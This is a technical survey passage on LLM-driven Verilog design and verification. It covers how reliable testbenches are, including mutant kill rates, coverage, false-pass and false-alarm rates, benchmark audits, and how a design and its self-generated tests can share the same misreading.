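Yin and colleagues found that MAGE with GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 alone on the original VerilogEval set. Each solved 146 of the 156 problems within five attempts. Of the 149 problems left after removing seven that Yin and colleagues considered flawed, MAGE solved 144 and GPT-5 alone solved 146. They do not state whether MAGE had the reference testbench. Allowing five attempts also raises the score of a model working alone, so a loop has even less room to improve on it than under pass@1.

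Agents can score highly without the reference testbench. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVE*, gave a single agent a simulator and up to 60 turns to write a design, a reference model and a testbench, then graded the result against a hidden reference. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent solved 96.8% of VerilogEval version 2 and 98.0% of RTLLM 2.0. The same model reached only 82.3% and 80.7% in Pan and colleagues' system. But Wu and colleagues had corrected inconsistent specifications, their grader accepts different delays where the specification allows them, and their agent had far more chances to revise its work. They do not report single-shot scores under these conditions, so it is unknown how much the repeated simulation and revision contributed.

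Larger circuits leave much more room for improvement. Yin and colleagues built seven circuits, including a RISC-V processor and a neural-network accelerator, averaging about 780 lines of RTL. GPT-5.4 solved one of the seven by repeated direct generation, even with a budget of at least 25 calls per circuit. MAGE with the same model also solved one, and 19 of 29 smaller modules taken from the circuits. Yin and colleagues' own system, which plans the modules first and generates a test for each, solved all seven, though its developers also chose the circuits.

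## How testbenches are themselves tested

A repair loop depends on its testbench, and the reference testbench that grades the final design can also have gaps. Researchers test both kinds in much the same way, by running them on designs already known to be correct or faulty and counting how often each testbench correctly passes or fails them.

### Four measures

The weakest requirement is that the testbench compiles. A file that compiles may still contain wrong expected values or check nothing at all.

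A stronger requirement is that the testbench accepts a correct design, usually the benchmark's reference design. This exposes wrong expected values and badly timed checks. However, a testbench that prints "pass" for every design also meets the requirement.

Researchers check whether a testbench detects faults by running it on mutants, which are copies of the correct design with one deliberate fault each. A mutation might change "less than" to "less than or equal", invert an output or delete an assignment. The kill rate is the share of mutants that the testbench rejects. It means little unless the testbench also accepts the correct design, because a testbench that rejects everything has a kill rate of 100%.

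The fourth measure, coverage, concerns only the stimulus. Line coverage is the share of the design's lines that ran during the simulation. Branch coverage is the share of the design's if-else and case alternatives that the simulation took, and toggle coverage is the share of signal bits that changed from 0 to 1 and back. Engineers can measure coverage without a reference design or mutants, but it doesn't show whether the testbench's verdicts are right.

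Reference designs and mutants are also fallible. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system that writes assertions, which are statements that must hold throughout a simulation. One circuit's reference design violated 31 of them because the assertions followed the design's documentation and the design contradicted it. A testbench can therefore be correct when it rejects a reference design.

A mutant may behave exactly like the original design, in which case no testbench can catch it. Such equivalent mutants are difficult to identify. In *GateTruth*, an audit of benchmark testbenches, Bhadra (2026) had excluded 72 mutants of his own designs as equivalent, but when he ran them anyway, his testbenches caught 36 of them.

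### Verdict against truth

Suppose a model writes 100 designs, of which 60 are correct, and a testbench gives the following verdicts.

| Verdict | Correct designs | Wrong designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 8 (false passes) | 62 |
| Rejected | 6 (false alarms) | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong designs that the testbench accepts, here 8/40, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct designs that it rejects, here 6/60, or 10%.

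A user sees only the verdicts, so the rows matter more in practice. Of the 62 accepted designs, 8 (13%) are wrong. Of the 38 rejected designs, 6 (16%) are correct, and a loop that treats every rejection as a design error would try to repair them.

These shares change with the model's quality, even if the testbench's two error rates stay the same. If 90 of the 100 designs are correct, the testbench accepts 81 correct designs and 2 wrong ones, and rejects 9 correct designs and 8 wrong ones. Only 2% of the accepted designs are now wrong, but more than half of the rejected ones are correct. Better design models therefore need testbenches with fewer false alarms, or most repairs will be unnecessary.

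### Full coverage with a wrong oracle

The two-input multiplexer from the background section shows that a testbench can reach full coverage and still miss a bug. The multiplexer's code has two branches, one for each value of *sel*. If the testbench sets all three inputs to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, both branches run and every signal changes in both directions, so line, branch and toggle coverage are all 100%. But the two data inputs are always equal, so a design that selects the wrong one passes, even though the testbench's expected outputs are all correct.

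Coverage also stays at 100% if the tests use all eight vectors but the expected outputs come from a misreading of *sel*, even though the false-alarm rate is then 100%. The coverage tool records only which parts of the design ran, so deleting the comparison with the expected outputs would not change the figure.

Coverage helps find untested behaviour once the expected outputs are reliable. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) reports that coverage feedback lowered its false-pass rate from 28.4% to 7.60% with GPT-4 on RTLLM 2.0. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that no single coverage metric can establish that verification is complete.

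### AutoBench and the AutoEval measure

*AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented the testbench generator that PromptV and CoopetitiveV use. The generator receives the description and the module's list of inputs and outputs, but never the design under test.

1. The model writes a throwaway version of the circuit. A script examines this code to decide whether the circuit has registers, and AutoBench adjusts the later prompts accordingly.
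2. The model summarises the description as a testbench specification and lists the scenarios to test.
3. It writes the driver in Verilog. The driver applies the inputs and saves the circuit's inputs and outputs to a text file.
4. It writes the checker in Python. The checker reads the file, computes the expected outputs and compares them with the actual ones.
5. Scripts look for missing scenarios and syntax errors, and the model fixes them or starts the file again.

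Qiu and colleagues chose Python for the checker because language models are trained on far more Python than Verilog and because Python can express the rules without circuit details. Step 5 of AutoBench doesn't correct wrong expected values, since AutoBench has nothing to compare them with.

The AutoEval evaluation method has three levels. Eval0 requires the testbench to compile, and Eval1 also requires it to pass the reference design. For Eval2, a language model writes up to ten mutants of the reference design, and the generated testbench must produce the same pass/fail result as the reference testbench on at least 80% of them.

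Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate ten testbenches for each of the 156 human-written VerilogEval problems. The table compares their pass@1, in percent, with that of a single direct request to the same model.

| Level | Direct request | AutoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Eval0 | 70.06 | 95.71 |
| Eval1 | 41.73 | 51.47 |
| Eval2 | 28.46 | 44.81 |
| Eval2, circuits without registers | 47.65 | 62.22 |
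| Eval2, circuits with registers | 7.73 | 26.00 |

Nearly half of the AutoBench testbenches that compiled rejected a correct design. Most of those that accepted it also passed Eval2, the mutant test, so false alarms were a bigger problem than missed mutants. Testbenches for circuits with registers were much harder to get right, because the checker has to predict when an output changes as well as its value. Huang and colleagues manually audited VeriAssist and found only 11 of 29 testbenches fully correct.

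If PromptV and CoopetitiveV had the same failure rates, almost half of their loops would begin with a testbench that doesn't compile or rejects correct designs. That would help explain why both systems let an agent edit the testbench.

The results also show why a testbench must do more than accept the reference design. With ten attempts per problem, the direct request reached 92.95% on Eval1, ahead of AutoBench's 88.46%. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the low coverage of the direct testbenches. A testbench that checks less is less likely to reject a correct design by mistake.

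Eval2 measures agreement with the reference testbench, so it can mark down a testbench that is better than the reference. If the reference misses three of ten faulty mutants, a testbench that catches all ten agrees with it on only seven and falls short of Eval2's 80% threshold, while one that misses the same three scores 100%. The threshold is also lenient. In *PRO-V-R1* (2025), raising it to 100% lowers the scores of the two systems compared from 85.26% to 76.28% and from 71.15% to 55.77%. At 80%, Xu and colleagues list later scores of 52.18% for AutoBench and 70.13% for its successor, CorrectBench.

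Qiu and colleagues also replaced the mutants with designs that GPT-4 Turbo had written from scratch, and AutoBench did about as well or better. This is closer to how a multi-agent system uses a testbench. But the score combines correct and wrong designs, so it doesn't show how often the testbenches caught the model's own mistakes.

### DVBench: meeting every condition at once

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test by requiring agents to build complete testbenches for 95 designs of 142 to 22,722 lines. The agents had to use the Universal Verification Methodology, a standard framework for large verification projects. They received each design's specification, inputs and outputs, but not its code. They could run their testbenches on the hidden reference design through a simulation service and inspect the results.

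A task counts as solved only if the testbench compiles, accepts the reference design, catches ten mutants, and reaches at least 90% line, branch, toggle and condition coverage. The agent's own reference model must also match the reference design's outputs exactly on input sequences that the agent has not seen.

The table shows how many tasks met each condition for the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5.

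| Condition | Codex with GPT-6 Astra (of 95) | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 95 | 94 |
| Accepts the reference design | 90 | 89 |
| Reference model matches exactly | 67 | 68 |
| Catches all ten mutants | 53 | 41 |
| At least 90% on all four kinds of coverage | 35 | 34 |
| All conditions | 20 | 16 |

The high acceptance figures are partly due to the simulation service, which let an agent revise its expected outputs until the reference design passed. Of the 90 Codex testbenches that accepted the reference design, 26 had a reference model that made wrong predictions on the unseen inputs. The agent had written the model and the stimulus together, and its tests did not expose the model's mistakes.

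Coverage and mutant detection often disagreed. Of the 35 Codex testbenches with high coverage, 10 missed at least one mutant, and of the 53 that caught every mutant, 28 did not meet the coverage threshold. The coverage condition therefore accounts for much of the low overall score, and a user who mainly wants to catch faults might give more weight to the 53 than to the 20. The threshold was attainable, though, because Qian and colleagues included a design only if an expert's testbench had exceeded 90% on every kind of coverage.

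The mutants were harder to catch than random edits. Experts reviewed each one and kept it only if it produced a visible difference under legal inputs. For example, one mutant of a buffer drops a value that repeats the previous one, so the testbench must send the same value twice in a row to catch it. Codex with GPT-6 Astra caught 86% of the mutants on average, but caught all ten mutants in a task only 56% of the time.

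Qian and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts from an earlier run of the same agent. In 35 the tests were insufficient, in 13 the reference model was wrong, and in 2 the simulation took too long. One network filter had to recognise the type code 0x0800. The agent tried other codes, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so its tests could not show whether the circuit compared that bit. When testing a serial port, the agent held an input steady for 64 clock cycles, which hid the difference between reading the current value and reading the previous one. More tests of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

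### NotSoTiny: when almost everything passes

Human-written testbenches can be weak too. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from Tiny Tapeout, a programme through which students, hobbyists and engineers have small chip designs manufactured. In each task, a language model must rewrite a module that has been removed from a project, with the remaining modules as context.

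The first attempt at grading the answers used the projects' own testbenches. For the three models tested, 95% to 97% of the code that compiled passed. On NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark, more than half of the code that compiled failed.

This may be because the Tiny Tapeout testbenches had a median coverage of about 67% and a median of one assertion. Only about 26% had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage. The number of assertions is a rough guide to how much a testbench checks, since a single assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values. The 95% to 97% pass rate is more direct evidence that the testbenches rejected very little.

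Ghorab and colleagues switched to formal equivalence checking with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool.

1. Yosys loads the original module and the generated one.
2. It joins them into a circuit called a miter, which feeds both the same inputs and compares their outputs.
3. For logic without registers, a solver searches for any input that makes the outputs differ. If none exists, the modules are equivalent.
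4. For circuits with registers, Yosys tries to prove that the modules agree after a reset and that agreement in earlier cycles guarantees agreement in the next. Ghorab and colleagues limited this reasoning to 30 cycles, so faults that take longer to appear may escape.

Qwen3-Coder scored highest under this method, at 23.4%, and its code compiled on 86.8% of the tasks. If 95% of that code had passed the projects' tests, the model would have scored about 82% in simulation.

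False passes account for only part of the difference. The model received no specification, so a module that differs from the original may still be a reasonable guess. The checker can also fail to prove that two equivalent circuits match. Bhadra notes that Yosys may struggle if a designer has renamed many registers, and that this kind of proof does not allow logic to move across registers. Ghorab and colleagues screened their tasks by comparing each original module with itself, and only 1,114 of 3,062 passed. The benchmark therefore contains only circuits that the tool could handle without manual adjustment.

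### Faults and gaps in RTLLM, VerilogEval and CVDP

Bhadra tested the reference testbenches of RTLLM 2.0 with mutants. He first ran each of the 50 reference designs through its own testbench and excluded four that did not compile or pass under his simulator. For the other 46, he generated 775 mutants.

The testbenches caught 440 mutants and missed 320, and 15 simulations timed out. The median kill rate was 74.0%, and 33 of the 46 testbenches fell below 95%, the minimum Bhadra set for his own benchmark. Thirteen caught every mutant and three caught none. One of those three, for an 8-bit adder, was tested on only one mutant, which inverted the sum.

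Larger designs tended to have weaker tests. The median kill rate was 100% in the third of designs with the fewest mutants, 75.0% in the middle third, and 61.4% in the third with the most. A few checks may be enough for a simple circuit, but a long design has many more places where a fault can go undetected.

One independent researcher did the audit. He didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true kill rates may be higher. His 95% standard is also demanding. He originally reported that all 60 testbenches in the main part of his own benchmark met it, then found errors in his method and reduced the number to 46.

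Several groups have found RTLLM problems whose testbenches reject correct designs. The clearest case is *radix2_div*, a divider whose reference design fails its own testbench. When the design divides 123 by 123, the testbench checks for 1, but the design outputs a different number. *TuRTLe* (2025) also lists this reference design as functionally incorrect. According to *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, the testbench requires a handshake signal that the description never mentions.

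VerilogEval has similar faults. In problem 99, the testbench connects two outputs that the reference module doesn't declare, so the simulation stops before it tests anything. *TuRTLe* found six reference designs that fail a synthesis check because a case statement omits some possibilities. These designs affect evaluations that require passing synthesis, but not ordinary simulation scores. Bhadra's audit does not cover VerilogEval, so it gives no kill rate to compare with RTLLM's.

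He also could not test CVDP's testbenches, because creating mutants requires a correct design. NVIDIA withholds the reference designs to keep them out of training data, and none of the 302 public problems he examined included one. CVDP's low pass rates show that its testbenches reject a lot of code, but not how many faults they miss.

### The effect on a reported pass rate

The two error rates determine how far a reported score differs from the true share of correct designs. If *c* is the true share, *p* is the false-pass rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate, then:

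reported pass rate = c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × p

RTLLM's median testbench failed to catch 26% of mutants. Suppose the testbenches accept the same share of wrong designs and reject no correct ones. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 60 + 0.26 × 40 = 70.4%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 92.6%. The gap between the models would shrink from 30 points to 22.

The inflation is smaller near the top of the scale. Under the same assumptions, a reported 95% corresponds to a true 93.2%. But the true failure rate is then 6.8% instead of 5%, which affects comparisons based on the share of failures that a system removed.

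This calculation is only an illustration, because a model's mistakes differ from mutants. Many generated designs are so wrong that even a weak testbench rejects them, which would make the false-pass rate lower than 26%. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes, so its false-pass rate could be higher than a weaker model's. Unlike false passes, false alarms lower the score of a system that follows the description faithfully.

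### From small modules to a processor

Ghorab and colleagues counted an average of 17 lines per design in VerilogEval, 38 in RTLLM and 71 in the part of CVDP they counted. Lu and colleagues' figure of 86 lines for RTLLM refers to the original 30 designs. The four chip components in *BugGen 2.0* (2026), a study of automatically inserted faults, have between 2,691 and 17,198 lines.

Errors accumulate as a design grows. If a model gets each module right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 20 modules of a larger circuit right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The connections between modules, which single-module benchmarks do not test, can also be wrong.

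A larger design is also harder to test. A few hundred random numbers exercise an adder fairly well because its output depends only on its current inputs. A processor's behaviour depends on the program it has been running, so a fault might appear only when one instruction uses the result of the instruction just before it. Random input bits may never form a program that does this.

Producing the expected outputs also becomes a substantial project. *BugGen 2.0* includes a processor core, FabScalar, whose verification relies on an instruction-set simulator, a C++ program that executes the same machine code as the processor and predicts the results. An agent system that designed a new processor from a specification would have to write such a simulator or obtain one that implements the same instructions.

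## When the design and its tests share the same mistake

A design passes a self-generated testbench if its outputs match the expected outputs for every input tested. Passing is evidence that the design is correct only to the extent that errors in the design and the expected outputs are independent, because a design can also pass when both contain the same mistake.

Even with a 100% kill rate, a testbench can accept a design that contains the testbench author's own misreading of the specification, because the faults in the mutants are unrelated to how that author understood the circuit.

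### A pulse in the wrong cycle

Suppose a specification reads "pulse *done* when ten cycles have been counted". The first cycle after the reset is cycle 1. The user wants *done* to be 1 in cycle 10 and 0 in every other cycle, and the reference design does exactly that. The RTL agent writes:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) count <= 0;
  else if (count < 15) count <= count + 1;

assign done = (count == 10);
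```

The last line is off by one, though it looks like a direct translation of the specification. The counter is 0 in cycle 1, so it reaches 10 in cycle 11. The reference design compares *count* with 9.

The testbench agent works separately and never sees this code. It takes the sentence to mean that ten full cycles must pass before the pulse, so it also chooses cycle 11:

```verilog
expected = (cycle == 11);
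if (done !== expected) mismatches = mismatches + 1;
```

The test runs for 12 cycles. All the values are 0 in cycles 1 to 8, and the table shows the rest of the waveform.

| Signal | Cycle 9 | Cycle 10 | Cycle 11 | Cycle 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *done* from the design | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected by the self-generated testbench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected by the reference testbench | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

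The self-generated testbench finds no mismatches in 12 checks, so MAGE's scoring formula would give the design 1.0. The reference testbench finds two mismatches, because the pulse is missing in cycle 10 and present in cycle 11. With that testbench, the design's score would be 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83.

A correct design would score 0.83 on the self-generated testbench, and a repair loop would then try to move its pulse to cycle 11. A longer test would not expose the mistake. If the testbench repeated the sequence 100 times, it would report 1,200 matches for the faulty design instead of 12.

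### How much a pass is worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose a system writes a correct design 75% of the time and a correct oracle 70% of the time, and its tests expose every difference between the two. A run then passes if both are right, or if both are wrong and agree.

If the errors are independent, both files are wrong in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of runs. Unrelated mistakes rarely match, so suppose two wrong versions agree 10% of the time. Now suppose a second system often makes the same mistake in both files. Its designs and oracles are each right as often as the first system's, but both are wrong in 20% of runs, and in those runs they agree 80% of the time.

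| Outcome | Independent errors (% of runs) | Shared errors (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.5 | 65 |
| Only the design right | 22.5 | 10 |
| Only the oracle right | 17.5 | 5 |
| Both wrong, and they agree | 0.75 | 16 |
| Both wrong, and they disagree | 6.75 | 4 |
| **Runs that pass** | **53.25** | **81** |

The share of passes with a correct design is:

P(both right) / [P(both right) + P(both wrong and they agree)]

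This gives 52.5/53.25, or 98.6%, with independent errors and 65/81, or 80.2%, with shared ones.

A pass is much weaker evidence that a design is correct when the design and its tests share errors than when their errors are independent. Without tests, 75% of the designs are correct. A pass adds only about five percentage points to the user's confidence when errors are shared, compared with almost 24 when they are independent. The testbench accepts 64% of wrong designs (16 out of 25) when errors are shared and 3% (0.75 out of 25) when they are independent. Anyone who saw only the internal pass rates would still prefer the system with shared errors, because it passes 81% of its runs instead of 53%.

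Shared errors also reduce false alarms from 30% of correct designs to 13%. The system therefore has fewer failures to repair and appears to run more smoothly, although its tests are less informative.

Failures are hard to interpret too. In *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) call a model-written oracle a "silver reference" and argue that when the same random process produces both the design and the oracle, nobody can be certain which one caused a mismatch. In the example with independent errors, the design is correct in 48% of the failed runs, the oracle is correct in 37%, and neither is correct in the rest.

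Their own testbench generator avoids the problem by requiring a trusted reference design. Any mismatch is then an error in the design under test, so the generator only has to find inputs that expose those errors. This works for benchmarks and for filtering training data, but a new circuit has no reference.

The calculation also assumes that the tests expose every difference, but real tests miss some. Huang, Kao and colleagues point out that the Python checkers in AutoBench and its successors receive only one set of outputs per clock cycle, so they can easily miss an output that reacts to an input mid-cycle. Gaps like this let wrong designs pass even when the oracle is based on a correct reading of the specification.

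### Two agents, one reading

A wrong design and its tests can agree in several ways. Two agents may misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, or one may see the other's file while writing its own. The system may edit the expected values to match a wrong design, or "repair" a correct design until it matches wrong expected values.

In the *done* example, the agents agree because each reads the same sentence as meaning cycle 11. Separate prompts and conversation histories cannot prevent this, since both prompts contain that sentence. The design may not even be wrong, because the wording allows either cycle and only the user knows which one they meant.

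The ambiguous benchmark problems in Li, Mandell and Pan's audit are similar. A system that settles on an interpretation the reference testbench rejects can consistently pass its own tests but fail the grading.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, warn that code and tests may converge on the same wrong interpretation when a description is ambiguous. In one experiment, five language models wrote tests for simple Python tasks from three weakened versions of each description. These tests caught more faults than tests written from the original description with the faulty code in view, by 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points depending on the version. The experiment doesn't directly measure shared misreadings, because the faulty programs apparently came from the original descriptions, not the weakened ones. Measuring them would require generating both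 code and tests from the same ambiguous description and counting how often they agreed on the wrong behaviour.

### Writing one file with the other in view

In their main experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes after it. They used three collections of Python problems with reference programs and tests.

1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task.
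2. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. They discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task.
3. The model wrote tests in one of two settings. In a fresh conversation, it had only the task description. In the other setting, the conversation already contained the description and the faulty program, presented as the model's own earlier answer.
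4. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

The tests from fresh conversations detected about 25% of the faults, and the tests written after the code detected about 14%. All five models had lower detection rates when they wrote the tests after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

When given both the description and the code, the models also relied mostly on the code. In a related comparison, adding the description to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Asking the models to summarise the code, reason step by step or check their tests afterwards did not close the gap.

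Tests written from the description alone seem to have detected more faults because their expected outputs were better, not because of their inputs. Line coverage was above 95% for every model, with or without the code in view. The description-only tests often triggered fewer faults, meaning that they less often made the faulty program behave differently from the reference. When a model saw the code, it was more likely to write a test that reached the fault but had the wrong expected output. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check whether those outputs matched the faulty program's, so the number of copied mistakes is unknown.

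Tests written in a fresh conversation still missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even though their expected outputs were based on explicit specifications. Better inputs could not have helped much, because the inputs already triggered the faults.

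The idea of separating code writing from test writing is older than most of the RTL systems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described *AgentCoder*, a Python system in which one agent writes the program and another writes the tests without seeing it. They argued that code can bias tests written right after it in the same conversation. For example, if the program doesn't handle an edge case, the tests may not check for it.

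They compared this arrangement with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests. The table shows the results, in percent, with GPT-3.5 on two sets of Python problems. An individual test counts as accurate if the benchmark's correct solution passes it.

| Measure | Single agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests, HumanEval | 61.0 | 87.8 |
| Accurate tests, MBPP | 51.8 | 89.9 |
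| Correct programs, HumanEval | 71.3 | 79.9 |
| Correct programs, HumanEval with more grading tests | 61.6 | 77.4 |
| Correct programs, MBPP | 79.4 | 89.9 |
| Correct programs, MBPP with more grading tests | 59.1 | 89.1 |

Extra grading tests reduced the single agent's score by 10 points on HumanEval and 20 on MBPP, compared with less than 3 points and 1 point for the separate agents. One would expect this if the single agent often overlooked the same edge cases in its code and its tests.

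The accuracy figures are less direct evidence of shared mistakes because they show how often a test rejects a correct program, not how often it accepts a wrong one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that writing both the code and the tests may distract the agent, and their comparison can't separate distraction from bias.

MAGE separates the two tasks for the same reason, but its testbench can still influence the design. Zhao and colleagues describe the sampling of a candidate design *r* as:

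r ~ P_T(r | p_sys, SP, TB)

MAGE draws the design at temperature *T* from a distribution that depends on the system prompt *p_sys*, the specification *SP* and the testbench *TB*, so every candidate's prompt contains the same expected values. An RTL agent that would otherwise have put the *done* pulse in cycle 10 may put it in cycle 11 to match the testbench. Drawing more candidates at a high temperature makes them more varied, but they all still depend on the testbench. Konstantinou and colleagues measured only the effect of code on tests, so their results do not show how strongly tests affect code.

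### Changing the expected values to match the design

A system can also create agreement by running the design and copying its outputs into the testbench. Wang, Yao and colleagues use a version of this in *Insights from Verification* (2025) to prepare training data for a Verilog model. They start with existing Verilog code and a specification that a language model wrote from it. GPT-4o drafts a testbench and adds tests until they cover enough lines of the code. In a final step called "Rectify", a simulator runs the original code, and GPT-4o revises the expected results wherever they differ from the actual ones. If they still differ after three rounds, the system discards the testbench. Of 8,291 examples, 6,704 produced a testbench that the original code passed.

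The procedure is defensible here because Wang and colleagues treat the existing code as the reference. But that code comes from a dataset of model-written Verilog, so when the tests reach a bug, its wrong output becomes an expected value. In a design loop, the same step would make the tests useless. If the testbench correctly expected the *done* pulse in cycle 10 and the design produced it in cycle 11, "Rectify" would change the expected cycle to 11.

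*RefEvo* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many testbench edits are necessary, so an edit does not always hide a fault. The system writes reference models in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. Engineers later use such models to check RTL, so an undetected error in a model can produce a wrong expected value in another testbench.

A planning agent breaks the task into parts, one agent writes the reference model, and another writes its testbench. A fourth agent, the arbiter, compares the simulation log with the specification. It can accept both files or request a syntax fix, a change to the model, or a change to the testbench.

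Zhang and colleagues designed the arbiter to prevent what they call "Coupled Validation Failure", in which a testbench fits the mistakes in a reference model and wrongly passes it. They tested the system on 20 hardware modules with five language models and compared the finished reference models with trusted RTL. Functional failures persisted when the system could repair only the reference model, and fell sharply when the arbiter could also edit the testbench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the full system succeeded on 19 of the 20 modules.

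Zhang and colleagues present the comparison as evidence of Coupled Validation Failure, but they also conclude from it that wrong tests caused many of the failures. A wrong test that rejects a correct model is a false alarm, whereas Coupled Validation Failure is a false pass. The experiment shows that a frozen testbench can stop a system from producing a correct model. The paper does not report the direct measure of Coupled Validation Failure, which would be the share of models that passed their own testbench and then failed against the trusted RTL.

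The arbiter may also miss a shared mistake. When the model and testbench disagree, it has a specific mismatch to investigate, but when they share a misreading, the log contains only passes and the arbiter can find the error only by comparing the simulated behaviour with the specification. If it reads an ambiguous sentence the same way as the other agents, it will accept both files.

### Changing a correct design to match a wrong test

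Freezing the testbench prevents changes to its expected values, but every repair then aims to match those values, even when they are wrong. If a loop always continued until the design matched the oracle, its final designs would be correct exactly as often as the oracle. In the illustrative calculation, that is 70%, lower than the 75% of first designs that were correct without any testing.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, found this kind of loss in Python. Each of four language models wrote a program and ten tests from the same description, then revised the program if a test failed. In one setting, the model was told only that its program had failed. In another, it also received the failing input, expected output and actual output. For comparison, the models did the same task with pre-built tests whose expected outputs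 were correct.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval before and after two rounds with detailed feedback. The last column gives the percentage of problems for which all of the model's own expected outputs were correct.

| Model | First program | After feedback from correct tests | After feedback from its own tests | Test sets with no wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 59.2 |
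| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 44.5 |

All four models improved with the correct tests and got worse with their own. They were much better at writing programs than at writing complete sets of correct tests. GPT-4o got 89.8% of its expected outputs right, but one wrong output is enough to make a correct program fail. If the errors had been spread randomly, only about 34% of its test sets would have been error-free (0.898^10). In fact 59% were, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems.

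In one case, GPT-4o's first program was correct, but its own test expected an output of 1 where the correct output was 4. After receiving the failed test, the model changed the program to follow the test's wrong interpretation.

Claude's own tests did more damage when they gave detailed feedback. After one round with these tests, Claude scored 93.9% if it learned only that the program had failed, but 87.2% if it also received the expected output. With correct tests, Claude scored higher with the details (97.0%) than without them (95.1%). MAGE's debug agent receives similarly detailed feedback and faces the same risk.

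Another experiment suggests that the expected outputs caused the harm. The models received the values of variables as the program ran on the generated inputs, but no expected outputs or pass/fail results. Claude then finished at 93.9% after two rounds, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than it had with its first programs.

Writing more tests did not help either. When GPT-4o wrote twenty tests per problem instead of ten, the share of its test sets with no wrong outputs fell from 59% to 48%, and its score after one round of detailed feedback fell from 89.0% to 87.8%.

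The losses are still much smaller than the test errors alone would suggest. GPT-4o ended at 91.5%, whereas changing every program to match its tests would have left it at 59%. The loop ran for only two rounds, and a model can recognise that a test is wrong and leave the program alone. Chen and colleagues think the method's success depends on this ability and the ability to find real faults.

The results were also more favourable on harder problems. On 450 problems from programming competitions, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round of feedback that showed only whether its program had failed. On medium-difficulty problems, it rose from 33.1% to 41.1%. Chen and colleagues explain that more of the first programs are wrong on hard problems, so a failed test is more likely to indicate a real fault. But the other three models did not improve overall with their own tests, and two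 got worse with both kinds of feedback.

Useful tests can outweigh wrong ones in RTL too. Pan and colleagues' simple test-and-repair loop, for example, improved DeepSeek's pass rate. Whether such a loop helps depends on how often the first design is right, how often the tests are right, and how readily the model changes a correct design to pass a wrong test.

### Whether a faulty testbench can still rank designs

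A defender of these loops might reply that a testbench doesn't have to be correct to be useful. A system with several candidate designs only needs a score that ranks correct ones above wrong ones. A few wrong expected values would lower every correct candidate's score slightly, but the worst designs would still fail many more checks.

The *done* example shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. The table gives the scores of five candidates over the same 12 cycles.

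| Candidate | Score from the self-generated testbench | Score from the reference testbench |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse in cycle 10 (correct) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Pulse in cycle 11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Pulse in cycle 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No pulse at all | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *done* always 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The self-generated testbench correctly puts the design that always outputs 1 in last place. But it ranks the correct design below one that never produces a pulse, and level with one that produces the pulse five cycles early. A system using this testbench could discard hopeless drafts, but would then choose the wrong design from the rest.

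A correct design fails every check in which the expected value is wrong. A faulty design passes the checks where it makes the same mistake as the oracle, but fails those where it is wrong and the oracle is right. The correct design therefore scores higher exactly when the faulty design makes more mistakes where the oracle is right than it shares with the oracle. The design with no pulse shares one mistake with the self-generated testbench, in cycle 10, and makes none where the expected value is right, so it scores higher than the correct design.

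Ranking candidates still requires the testbench's errors to be independent of the candidates' errors. A testbench with many wrong values can rank candidates well if none of them reproduces its errors, but just two wrong values can lead to a bad choice if a candidate comes from the same misreading.

VeriMoA lost less than five points with generated tests, which suggests that imperfect tests can be good enough when they have only a small role in choosing designs. Training experiments by Wang and colleagues also offer some support. The researchers had a small model write two designs for each specification, compared them using testbenches from their "Rectify" procedure, and trained the model to prefer the design that passed more tests. Pass@1 rose from 49.8% to 52.4% on RTLLM 2.0 and from 47.8% to 49.3% on VerilogEval version 2.

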